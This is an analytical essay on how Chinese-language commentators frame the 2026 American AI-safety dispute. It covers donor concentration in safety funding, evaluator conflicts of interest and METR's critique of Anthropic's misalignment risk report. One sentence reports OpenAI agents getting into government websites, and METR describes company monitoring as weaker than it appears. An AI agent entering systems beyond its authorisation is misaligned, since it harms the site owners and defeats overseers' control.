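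Huang's position is more moderate than the phone call suggests. 新浪财经's *黄仁勋：驳斥AI末日论，AI是工程革命而非神秘超自然力量* (2026) ("Jensen Huang refutes AI doom talk: AI is an engineering revolution, not a mysterious supernatural force") summarises his long interview with the American journalist Ezra Klein. Huang said that a company that cannot contain its models should not release them, and that a laboratory that cannot control even its own experiments should stop work. He wanted to rely mainly on existing laws, including product liability, and opposed exempting AI companies from them. He said that Nvidia spends 80% of its engineering resources on testing and 20% on design, while most AI laboratories do the reverse.

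Huang has even proposed something close to Amodei's plan. According to Guancha, he wants several independent bodies to evaluate AI companies, as auditors check accounts, so that developers do not judge themselves. The two men differ more on what the danger is. Amodei thinks AI systems may soon become too powerful for any company to manage alone, while Huang thinks the danger is faulty products and holds their makers responsible. Huang's definition suits Nvidia, which can keep selling chips at full speed while its customers are blamed for accidents. This supports Zhou's first claim better than the remark at Goldman Sachs does, because Huang, too, is defining danger in a way that would benefit his company.

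### Interests on every side

Two Chinese-language articles on Huxiu had criticised both camps weeks before Zhou did. The one from 商隐社, by 浩然 (Haoran), is titled 五个男人的一台"AI末日"戏 ("Five men put on an 'AI doomsday' show"). According to the article, each man has an interest. Amodei wants a higher price for Anthropic's shares. Sam Altman wants an excuse to delay OpenAI's listing while its losses are large. Elon Musk gains if the leaders slow down, because his own company is behind. Huang sells the chips. Trump has to reassure voters who blame data centres for higher electricity bills. Huxiu's summary calls doom talk a marketing tool for gaining discourse power in the market (市场话语权).

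The explanation is too easy, because it attributes the same behaviour to opposite circumstances and so could fit almost any behaviour. Amodei supposedly warns of danger because he is about to sell shares, and Altman because he is not. Musk's behaviour is harder for everyone to explain. Huxiu's translation of Duncan reports that Musk dismissed Coxon's warning as a psychological operation, yet within days he reposted Amodei's essay with the words "Dario is right".

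浩然 is more convincing when comparing the companies' warnings with their conduct. OpenAI had dropped its ban on military uses by January 2024, and in late 2025 it removed "safety" from its mission description in a company document. But 浩然 also argues that if debate can prevent a disaster, it was never a doomsday. Governments have negotiated limits on nuclear weapons for decades, yet few people think a nuclear war would be harmless.

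In the other article, 动察Beating examines who is manufacturing AI anxiety (谁在给我们制造AI焦虑) and finds that both sides pay for opinions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, spent $8 million on a campaign that included advertisements of mothers describing their children's suicides. Build American AI, which opposes strict rules, offered online creators $5,000 for an optimistic post and was backed by more than $140 million of political money. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder said she had turned down an offer to tell her viewers that AI would kill them, using a script that specified how frightened she should look.

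动察Beating's best example of Zhou's first claim is Project Glasswing. Anthropic warned that AI had crossed a dangerous threshold, limited access to a model that could find software flaws to twelve organisations, including Apple and Amazon's cloud business, and charged $125 per million tokens of output. The writer, Sleepy, concludes that the power to define the risk had become the power to set the price (定价权). The two are connected, since a company that decides a model is too dangerous for general sale also chooses its customers. But Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in usage credits, so the price alone overstates what it was earning from the warning.

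Sleepy also cites a recruitment page for one of the safety campaigns, which asked for builders, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans. Ordinary people are therefore not absent from the argument, but they often appear because a public relations firm has chosen them to deliver a prepared message.

### The Accenture deal

Zhou thinks the Accenture deal turned Amodei's warning into a business within a week. On 18 September Anthropic announced that Faculty, Accenture's AI arm, would lead evaluations of its models. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to test AI.

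Accenture has a conflict of interest apart from the fees Anthropic pays it, because it makes money by helping businesses and governments use AI. If Faculty found a serious fault in an Anthropic model, Accenture's own clients might postpone projects that depended on it. Accenture could manage without Anthropic much more easily than without customers who trust AI. Zhou is right to see this as a weakness in the plan.

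The speed of the deal proves less than Zhou suggests. Two large companies are unlikely to have negotiated a $2 billion commitment in six days, so Anthropic had probably been working on it before Amodei published his essay. Zhou could reply that the essay therefore advertised a product already in preparation. But it is equally possible that Amodei decided AI companies needed outside evaluators and arranged for some before telling other companies to do the same.

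The deal also fits badly with Zhou's second claim. Accenture is a global consulting firm that did not grow out of effective altruism, the Rationalist forums or Dustin Moskovitz's philanthropy. Anthropic went outside that small network and still chose an evaluator with a stake in the result. The problem seems to come from letting a company choose and pay its own evaluator, whether or not the two belong to the same network.

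A more important event came on 29 September, when the heads of the largest AI companies had lunch at the White House and signed a "morally binding" commitment, which Trump also signed. Görgen (2026) writes in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that the commitment recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards. No public authority receives the reports or can punish a company that breaks its word. This happened although OpenAI had just confirmed that its agents had got into websites of the Department of Commerce and the SEC, which regulates America's financial markets.

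The pledge supports Zhou's conclusion that AI companies supervise themselves, but it undermines Zhou's explanation for it. If defining the danger brought power, Amodei would have had to persuade Washington that AI was dangerous before he gained any. But the president had called the danger a hoax two weeks earlier, and he still left the companies in charge of their own audits. They kept their freedom because the government did not want to regulate them, and they would have kept it even if nobody had believed the warnings.

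Zhou's third claim, that the public has no say, is mostly right about who took part. Austin (2026) makes the same complaint in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, citing a poll in which 57% of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation and 63% wanted a pause in AI development and data-centre building until safeguards were ready. A public with such clear views is less helpless than Zhou suggests because it can vote, but voters cannot enforce the pledge of 29 September.

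### Discourse power

Chinese officials and scholars usually use "discourse power" to mean power among countries. They argue that Western governments, media and universities set the terms in which the world discusses human rights, trade or technology, and that China should have a greater say. The power comes from choosing the categories. Once everyone accepts a category, a rule based on it looks neutral, even if it burdens one country much more than another.

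How regulators define a dangerous AI model affects which companies their rules restrict. A definition based on whether anyone can download and alter the model would mainly affect Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which give away their best models. A definition based on the computing power used in training would mainly affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and one based on harm to children would cover popular chatbots in both China and the United States. Each definition describes a real risk, so an argument about discourse power can correctly identify who benefits from a rule without showing that the rule is unnecessary.

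Zhou uses the term "discourse power" and agrees that definitions come before rules. But the contest Zhou describes is mainly among companies, donors and politicians inside the United States, and the general public loses. In the account of Trump's call, China is the rival that would gain from an American slowdown, but Zhou does not ask for China to have a larger role. A nationalist could accept Zhou's premises and demand more influence for Beijing. Zhou's own reasoning points towards public control of AI, which would be as awkward for Chinese companies and officials as for American ones.

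The legal scholar Zheng Ge (郑戈) gave the version closer to ordinary Chinese usage in August, before the September dispute. He spoke to the journal *Beijing Cultural Review* (文化纵横) in *4700亿美元蒸发后，美国终于暴露封杀中国AI的真实算盘* (2026) ("After $470 billion evaporates, the US finally exposes its real calculations in shutting out Chinese AI"). In July Moonshot had released Kimi K3, a free model that was nearly as good as the best American ones and cost less than a tenth as much to use as Claude Fable 5. American AI shares lost about $470 billion in three days.

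An OpenAI strategy executive then suggested that Washington's best response to Chinese open models was to "create a lot of regulatory risk" (制造大量监管风险), so that American firms would avoid them out of uncertainty. The journal's editors concluded that worry about safety had become a "regulatory moat" (监管护城河) around closed models. This is some of the best evidence in Chinese for the view, because an insider apparently recommended using rules to frighten customers away from competitors. It shows how a company might exploit a safety concern, but not that the concern is baseless. American business was also divided. More than 70 companies signed a letter opposing a ban on Chinese open models, but Anthropic did not.

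Zheng's claim about effective altruism is weaker. He argues that it shares a root with accelerationism and the anti-democratic "Dark Enlightenment", because all three treat politics and democratic deliberation as obstacles that slow things down and should be avoided. This describes Yudkowsky's "pivotal act" well enough, but it fits poorly with effective altruists in Washington, who have mostly wanted to use politics to slow technology down. Donors paid for congressional fellows, and campaigners want Congress to pass a law.

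Scholars can turn the same argument against the accelerationists. In June 2026, *Twenty-First Century* (二十一世紀), a Hong Kong journal outside the mainland press, published an essay whose title asks whether accelerationism is a "Washington Consensus 2.0" for the digital age. The original Washington Consensus was a set of free-market policies that American-backed institutions urged on poorer countries. If both "slow down" and "speed up" can count as American attempts to set the world's rules, the accusation does not help decide which policy is right.

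### Official Chinese texts

None of these writers speaks for the Chinese government. A search for 有效利他主义 ("effective altruism") together with the names of state outlets found no article in *People's Daily*, Xinhua or *Global Times*, though it did return 硅谷101's interview with Afra on the commercial site TMTPost. One search cannot rule out that state media or state think tanks have used the term, but there is no sign so far that the story of effective altruism's donors has become an official argument.

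*People's Daily* printed a conversation about AI governance on 11 September, the same week that Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay caused alarm in America. Its commentator Li Zheng (李拯) spoke with Zhu Minwu (朱珉迕), a commentator at Shanghai's *Jiefang Daily*, under a headline about using good governance to guide AI towards good ends. Li began by saying that AI brings both great opportunities and challenges for governance, and quoted Xi Jinping's call for AI to develop in a direction that benefits humanity.

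Xi's phrase 向上向善、造福人类 (roughly "upward and towards the good, for the benefit of humanity") recurs in official writing. China's state broadcaster, CCTV, put it in the headline of a July commentary on Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. On 8 October *People's Daily* combined it with a call for the benefits of AI to reach the people of all countries more fairly. This argument about who shares in AI is compatible with the idea of discourse power, but people can accept it without believing that American warnings are a trick.

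Chinese officials have also treated loss of control as a real risk. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, issued in September 2025 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, includes preventing loss of control among its principles. The framework is guidance, not law, but it commits the regulator to taking seriously a danger that 商隐社 treats as marketing. In January 2026 *People's Daily* explored the subject further in a conversation with Zeng Yi (曾毅) about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. Zeng is a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and heads an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing.

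Official scientific publishing also covers the philosophical dispute. In an article on the journal site of the China Association for Science and Technology, Chen Yun (陈云) contrasts "effective accelerationism" with what Chen calls "superalignment-ism" (超级对齐主义), the school that puts control of AI first. Chen treats them as rival philosophies of technology and proposes a humanism that rejects both utopia and doomsday. The abstract does not attribute either position to its donors.

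On 23 September, Chen Yuli (陈玉立) asked in Huxiu why China was quiet while America argued about AI doom. China was quiet about the American argument more than about the risk. The page's keywords include regulation, courts and 备案, the system under which companies register AI services with the authorities, which suggests that Chen looked for the answer in Chinese rules. Bass had said China was quiet because it controls its messaging. Both explanations could be true, since a government that censors public argument can still regulate the danger.

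### The Safe AI Forum

Some of the money that critics trace through Washington helped Chinese and Western researchers discuss common dangers, which complicates the idea that this philanthropy serves one country against another. Open Philanthropy gave a grant of $1,167,513 to the Safe AI Forum, which convenes the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Leading Chinese scientists take part in these meetings, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao (姚期智) of Tsinghua University.

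The sum is small for Open Philanthropy, whose two grants to the think tank CSET came to $97 million, more than eighty times as much. A Chinese critic could fairly say that the donors spent far more on advising the American government than on talking to Chinese scientists. But a donor who wanted only to hold China back would have had little reason to pay for the dialogues.

None of the Chinese articles on the funding network appears to mention the grant. Zhou's account of the network begins with Moskovitz and Tallinn's shares in Anthropic and Open Philanthropy's gift to OpenAI, which fit the argument about a closed American circle much better. A Chinese nationalist might ask whether American donors were shaping what Chinese scientists say about AI, and Trump's allies, who already accuse effective altruists of preferring foreigners, could cite the grant as an example. Chinese regulators' concern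 about loss of control is harder to attribute to this money, because they expressed it in a state document and the grant went to a forum for scientists.

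## Whether donors decide what safety organisations find

Most of the views in the Chinese coverage depend on whether donors decide what safety organisations find. If they do, there is little reason to trust the organisations' warnings or their reassurances. There is hardly any evidence that donors tell researchers what to conclude. But donors have much influence over which questions researchers study and who studies them, and a single grantmaker supplies most of the money.

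### Afra's defence

The best Chinese-language defence of the donors comes from the journalist Afra, in the 硅谷101 interview that 钛媒体 carried on 5 November 2026. She dismissed Kevin Bass's story as a conspiracy theory because, in her view, the effective altruists are open about wanting to keep AI under control.

Afra also said that the institutions employing researchers "just give you the money" (只管给你钱), take little interest in the direction of the research and ask nobody to change their beliefs.

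Afra is less comfortable with the amount of money. Her example was Kevin Roose, a former *New York Times* reporter who accepted some money from sources with an EA background while writing *The AGI Chronicles*. Critics asked whether he had to put the donors' agenda into the book. Afra thought it was more serious that such a rich movement may start deciding which problems count as important, and she believes this has already happened. Even an honest researcher may choose a topic because it comes with a salary.

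Afra took part in a fellowship in London at GovAI, an institute that studies AI governance, and many of her friends are effective altruists. These ties make her well informed but not detached.

### Two donors who did not get their way

The second half of the interview appeared the next day as 网易's *对话Vitalik* (2026) ("A conversation with Vitalik"). The guest was Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. He started giving to effective altruist charities after reading that $2,000 spent on mosquito nets could save a life. In 2021 he gave several charities a large amount of cryptocurrency. The Future of Life Institute's share sold for $400–600 million, as he remembers it. The institute confirms that he is its largest donor to date.

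At the time, the institute worked on every kind of threat to human survival. It later focused on AI safety and moved towards political action. Buterin asked it to widen its interests again, and it refused.

This is the most direct test of donor control in the Chinese coverage, and the institute did not give in to its donor, Buterin. But he had already given the money, and the institute did not need a second gift. A donor who gives every year can object more effectively. The refusal also shows that an organisation can be independent of its donor without being accountable to anyone else.

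Buterin puts the chance that AI or some other threat will wipe out humanity at about 10%, though he admits that he can't say why it should be 10% and not 3% or 30%. His disagreement is about method. He told 网易's readers that effective altruism works very well in contests between people and nature, but less well in contests between people. A malaria charity can measure what its nets do, while a campaign to slow down AI has to guess how companies and rival governments will respond. Buterin would rather pay for technologies that protect people without concentrating power, such as vaccines, air filters and better cybersecurity.

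Open Philanthropy had a similar disappointment with OpenAI. Holden Karnofsky joined the board after the $30 million grant in 2017, but by the time staff and investors overruled the directors in 2023, Microsoft had invested more than 400 times as much and the grant no longer mattered much. In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser posted *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026), appealing for people to help give money away at Coefficient Giving. One reader replied that the OpenAI grant "looks fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight".

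### How much money, and from how few donors

Both cases suggest that a donor's influence depends on how much of the recipient's future budget the donor controls. In AI safety, one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, controls a lot of that money. It more than tripled its grants for technical AI safety, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives a broader total that also includes security work and training for new researchers. That total rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and should pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

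Some individual grants are now larger than the old annual budgets. Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving, received $160 million. Redwood Research is due to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, $68 million over three.

The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, compares the main funders. Many of its figures are estimates, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another.

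| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Others listed | about $29 million | about $50 million |

On these figures, Coefficient supplied about 72% of the money in 2025 and will supply about 56% in 2026, even though its giving has more than doubled. Much of the change comes from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The field is therefore becoming less dependent on one couple partly by taking money that comes from an AI company's shares.

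An organisation's funding can also look more varied than it is. In January, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced commitments that the research group FAR AI had received in 2025 from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and others. Longterm Wiki (2026), which copies Coefficient's grant records, lists a single grant of $28,675,000 to FAR AI in September 2025. If the total was just over $30 million, Coefficient provided about 95% of it. Another supporter that FAR AI named, the think tank CSET, was itself set up largely with Open Philanthropy's money.

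Much more money may be coming. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compared to four or five Gates Foundations. Stan notes that this is a modelled projection, and it covers every cause, not just AI safety. Muehlhauser's more relevant estimate is that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over several years. Torres expects Anthropic's listing to send "billions and billions" to effective altruism and thinks this should worry everyone.

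### Telling grantees what to conclude

Donors could influence findings by telling grantees what to conclude, by funding people who already agree with them, or by making grantees afraid of losing the next grant. Each method would leave different evidence.

Grantees' results don't always agree with their donors' beliefs or with one another, as they should if donors gave instructions. Berger and Oehlsen describe two papers, both from groups that Open Philanthropy had funded, on whether language models help people make biological weapons. One found that the models could help people with little or no laboratory training develop new pathogens. The other, from RAND, found that current models did not substantially raise the risk of an attack. The researchers tested somewhat different conditions, but a funder that dictated results would have stopped the RAND paper, because it weakened one of Open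 Philanthropy's main arguments for worrying about AI.

Open Philanthropy also held a contest for essays that might change its mind about AI risk, and gave the top prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a paper that strongly challenged its thinking. Open Philanthropy chose these examples itself, so they show that its grantees can disagree with it but not how often they do.

Afra goes too far, though, when she says that funders take little interest in the direction of research. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, describes taking such an interest during two and a half years at Coefficient. A grantmaker can ask an applicant to expand one line of work and shrink another, suggest whom to hire, or pay the second half of a grant only if the applicant reaches milestones. Hazell spent about a third of his time on other tasks, including advising grantees on strategy.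 Muehlhauser, too, writes that proposals often receive "some creative steering and reshaping".

None of this requires anyone to falsify a result, and much of it is probably useful advice. But suppose a group proposes to study both AI-designed viruses and biased hiring software, and the grantmaker offers to pay for twice as much work on viruses and none on hiring. The group will then publish findings only about viruses, even though all of them are honest. Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, sees this risk, and in his annual letter he warned his staff against thinking they had all the answers and treating grantees "almost like subcontractors".

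### Funding people who already agree

A donor can influence what researchers report by choosing whom to fund, without telling them what to say. For example, 200 of 1,000 qualified researchers might expect AI to cause a catastrophe. A funder looking for people who take the danger seriously might support 50 researchers, 40 of them from that group. A journalist who interviewed those 50 would report that 80% of experts expect a catastrophe, although the true figure is 20% and everyone answered honestly.

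These numbers are invented, but the way Coefficient finds its grantees makes some selection likely. Hazell estimates, with low confidence, that only 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. These grantmakers increasingly look for recipients themselves. Coefficient's staff identify a gap, recruit a founder and help to start the organisation, which Muehlhauser calls "strategy-driven creation of new grantees". To make time for this, they closed a programme through which anyone could propose work on AI governance. It had been one of the main ways for people they did not know to seek funding, and it closed while the money available was growing.

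Some grantees also choose whom to fund by recommendation. FAR AI gives other researchers part of a $12 million grant it received from Open Philanthropy. According to *Grantmaking*, its page on the programme, it considers only people nominated by established experts because it lacks the staff to assess more applications, but it plans to open the programme to the public. Until then, a young researcher who thinks the established experts are wrong will find it harder to get a nomination.

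Grantmakers may resemble one another too. To show that newcomers could succeed, Muehlhauser named four colleagues he had hired early in their careers. A reader answered that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. The host 泓君 had heard that, in the wider community, people who say they are not effective altruists can't get into some events in San Francisco. This is hearsay, which Afra neither confirmed nor denied.

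Early funding also shaped the supply of researchers. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a summer programme that some students ran on the side. The programme became MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which has grown from five fellows in its first group to several groups a year of about 100 people each. It reports that more than 80% of its former participants work full-time on AI safety and security, some of them at the largest AI companies and government institutes. Many of these people learned the subject in the same place, so their warnings about AI are not all independent.

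Jacobin makes the harshest version of this criticism, describing effective altruism as a "self-selecting, insular subculture" that gives money to its own members. The two biological-weapons papers and the essay prize are evidence against this. In its early years, Open Philanthropy also funded people who disagreed about what the risks were and how to reduce them, because it was unsure what would help. Berger and Oehlsen call this "a feature of our approach, not a bug". But a funder can welcome debate about how AI might cause a catastrophe and still leave out people who think copyright or wages matter more. Critics of the Washington fellowships made the same complaint in 2023.

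### Fear of losing the next grant

Grantees who feared for their next grant would probably stay silent more often than they would make false statements. They would avoid criticising the funder, especially when it paid for most of their work and a renewal was close. The Future of Life Institute fits this prediction, since it could refuse its largest donor once it had the money.

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) reports that many of the grantmaker's best grantees want no single source to provide more than a minority of their money. They seem to worry about donor influence, though some may simply want to look independent, which matters to a group that advises legislators. Hazell described the imbalance of power from the grantmaker's side, writing that a badly worded email "can carry more weight than you intend".

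Personal ties can make criticism even more awkward. Berger volunteered in a footnote to his letter that his wife joined MATS as a research manager in December 2025. There is no sign that this affected any grant, but a MATS employee who thought Coefficient's strategy was foolish might hesitate to say so publicly.

This explanation is hard to test because withheld criticism leaves no record. Researchers could count how often each organisation criticised Anthropic or Coefficient in the months before and after a grant renewal, but nobody appears to have done so.

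Medicine has better evidence on sponsorship. In a 2017 Cochrane review of drug and device studies, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that studies sponsored by manufacturers reported favourable results about 27% more often than other studies. The sponsored studies did no worse on the standard checks for bias, so the difference probably came from earlier choices, such as comparing a new drug with a weak rival. A sponsor can affect a study's findings by choosing the question, as Afra feared. Because a drug maker profits from a particular result, the comparison fits a consulting firm that Anthropic pays to test its models better than it fits Coefficient's grantees. Coefficient has no product to sell, although its main donors own shares in Anthropic or have given them to a charity.

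### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Several of METR's donors have a financial interest in Anthropic, so METR's two reports on the company in the autumn of 2026 are a test of whether donors decide its findings. Bass's theory is consistent with METR either reassuring people to protect the value of Anthropic's shares or adding to the alarm.

On 20 October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning an AI system pursuing aims its makers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the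 public version also led METR to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

The evaluator probably wasn't trying to protect the shares, since it published this a month before they began trading, and it would not have agreed that the risk was low if it had been trying to spread alarm.

METR's two reports are worse for Anthropic together than either is alone. If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, as METR said, that reassurance will weaken as the models improve. On 5 November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. It added that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration.

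A sceptic could answer that investors remember only that an outside body concluded the risk was low. The reports also can't rule out selection effects, because people who join METR usually worry about AI already. They cover only METR, and Redwood or FAR AI might behave differently.

Anthropic limited what METR could tell the public about its November estimate. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to take METR's word for much of the argument. This constraint came from the company under review, so changing METR's donors would not have removed it.

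### What a claim's origin can and cannot show

Rejecting a claim only because of where it came from is a mistake that philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from people's fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. Several of the Chinese articles come close to this fallacy when they conclude that a warning is false because of who paid for it.

A claim's source can still affect how persuasive it should be. Suppose you think a new model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. An impartial evaluator approves 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, so its approval raises the chance that the model is safe from 50% to 82%. A second evaluator, which depends on the developer's goodwill, approves 95% of safe models and 60% of unsafe ones, so its approval raises the chance to only 61%.

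If the evaluator rejects the model, the chance that it is unsafe rises to 89%, whether or not the evaluator depends on the developer. A dependent evaluator rejects fewer dangerous models, but it also rejects very few safe ones, so its rejections are equally strong evidence of danger. Similarly, if METR's ties make it lenient towards Anthropic, readers have reason to discount its view that the risk is low, but not its criticism of the risk report.

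The calculation works only if readers know which findings benefit the donors. If donors gain from alarm, readers should discount warnings and trust reassurances. Bass says the donors gain from both, which leaves his readers no way to learn anything from METR's reports.

A suspicious origin is a good reason to check a claim. Anyone can check the figures that Epoch AI publishes on computing power, but a grantmaker's opinion of a grantee is harder to check. Muehlhauser says one advantage of working at Coefficient is "special funder access to private information" about grantees and what they have achieved. That information may well lead to better grants, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

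### What critics and funders propose

Western critics disagree about what is wrong with the money, so they propose different solutions. Some, like Williams, want people outside effective altruism to lead the opposition to AI. Jacobin argues that AI safety now fails the movement's own tests for choosing causes. It says the problem isn't tractable, because nobody knows how to make AI safe, and is hardly neglected, because the field's leading company floated at around $1.5 trillion. On neglect, Jacobin confuses money for building AI with money for checking it. Coefficient Giving estimates that philanthropists spend about twenty times as much on climate change as on AI safety. Jacobin is more convincing when it says that some safety research, including work on training models with human feedback, has made commercial models perform better, so donors who pay for such research may be subsidising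 the companies they worry about.

Coefficient's answer is to find more donors. It admits that it and Good Ventures account for "a concentrated share" of the funding, and that other donors could correct its blind spots. For example, it was slow to see that better models had made technical safety research more useful, while a smaller fund was already paying for some of that work. Other donors can support groups that Good Ventures will not, such as some conservative organisations working on AI policy.

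A limit on any one donor's share gives other donors extra influence. If a group accepts no more than half its budget from Good Ventures and has raised $3 million elsewhere, it can take up to $3 million from Good Ventures. When a new donor gives $1 million, the group can accept another $1 million from Good Ventures. Coefficient has sometimes made formal offers to match other gifts dollar for dollar.

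But new donors will reduce the conflict of interest only if their money comes from a different source, and much of the expected wealth will come from shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. Ten shareholders in the same company are less likely than one to impose a personal whim, but they all lose money if the company fails. METR's *Why donate?* rules out gifts from employees of AI companies but doesn't mention outside investors or former employees, who may own just as many shares.

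The European AI & Society Fund works differently, pooling money from 17 partners. Its *Annual report 2025* lists support for 60 organisations and 14 fellows in 27 countries. The fund invites applications through open calls and received a record 325 proposals in 2025, according to its *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026*. Pooling makes it harder for one donor to punish a grantee, and open calls let applicants the fund doesn't already know apply. The fund has preferences too, since more than half of the groups it supports work on social or environmental justice, and some campaign against the power of large technology companies. It also gave away only €2.4 million in 2025, less than 1% of what Coefficient spent on AI safety.

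Lightcone Commons, a new American fund, plans four grant rounds a year and an application process meant to be quicker than that of Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its first money comes partly from Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, according to the *ai safety funder bulletin*, so the fund will involve more people in grant decisions before it draws on a wider range of donors.

Coefficient could make its judgement easier to check without waiting for anyone else. The reader who criticised its OpenAI grant asked Coefficient to reflect publicly on what had gone wrong. It could also fund more work by people who expect to prove it wrong, as it did with its essay contest. Longer grants would ease grantees' fear of not being renewed. Epoch AI will not need to ask for another grant for about three years, so it has time to publish something its funder dislikes. But a funder who commits money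 for years can do little if the grantee changes direction, as Buterin discovered.
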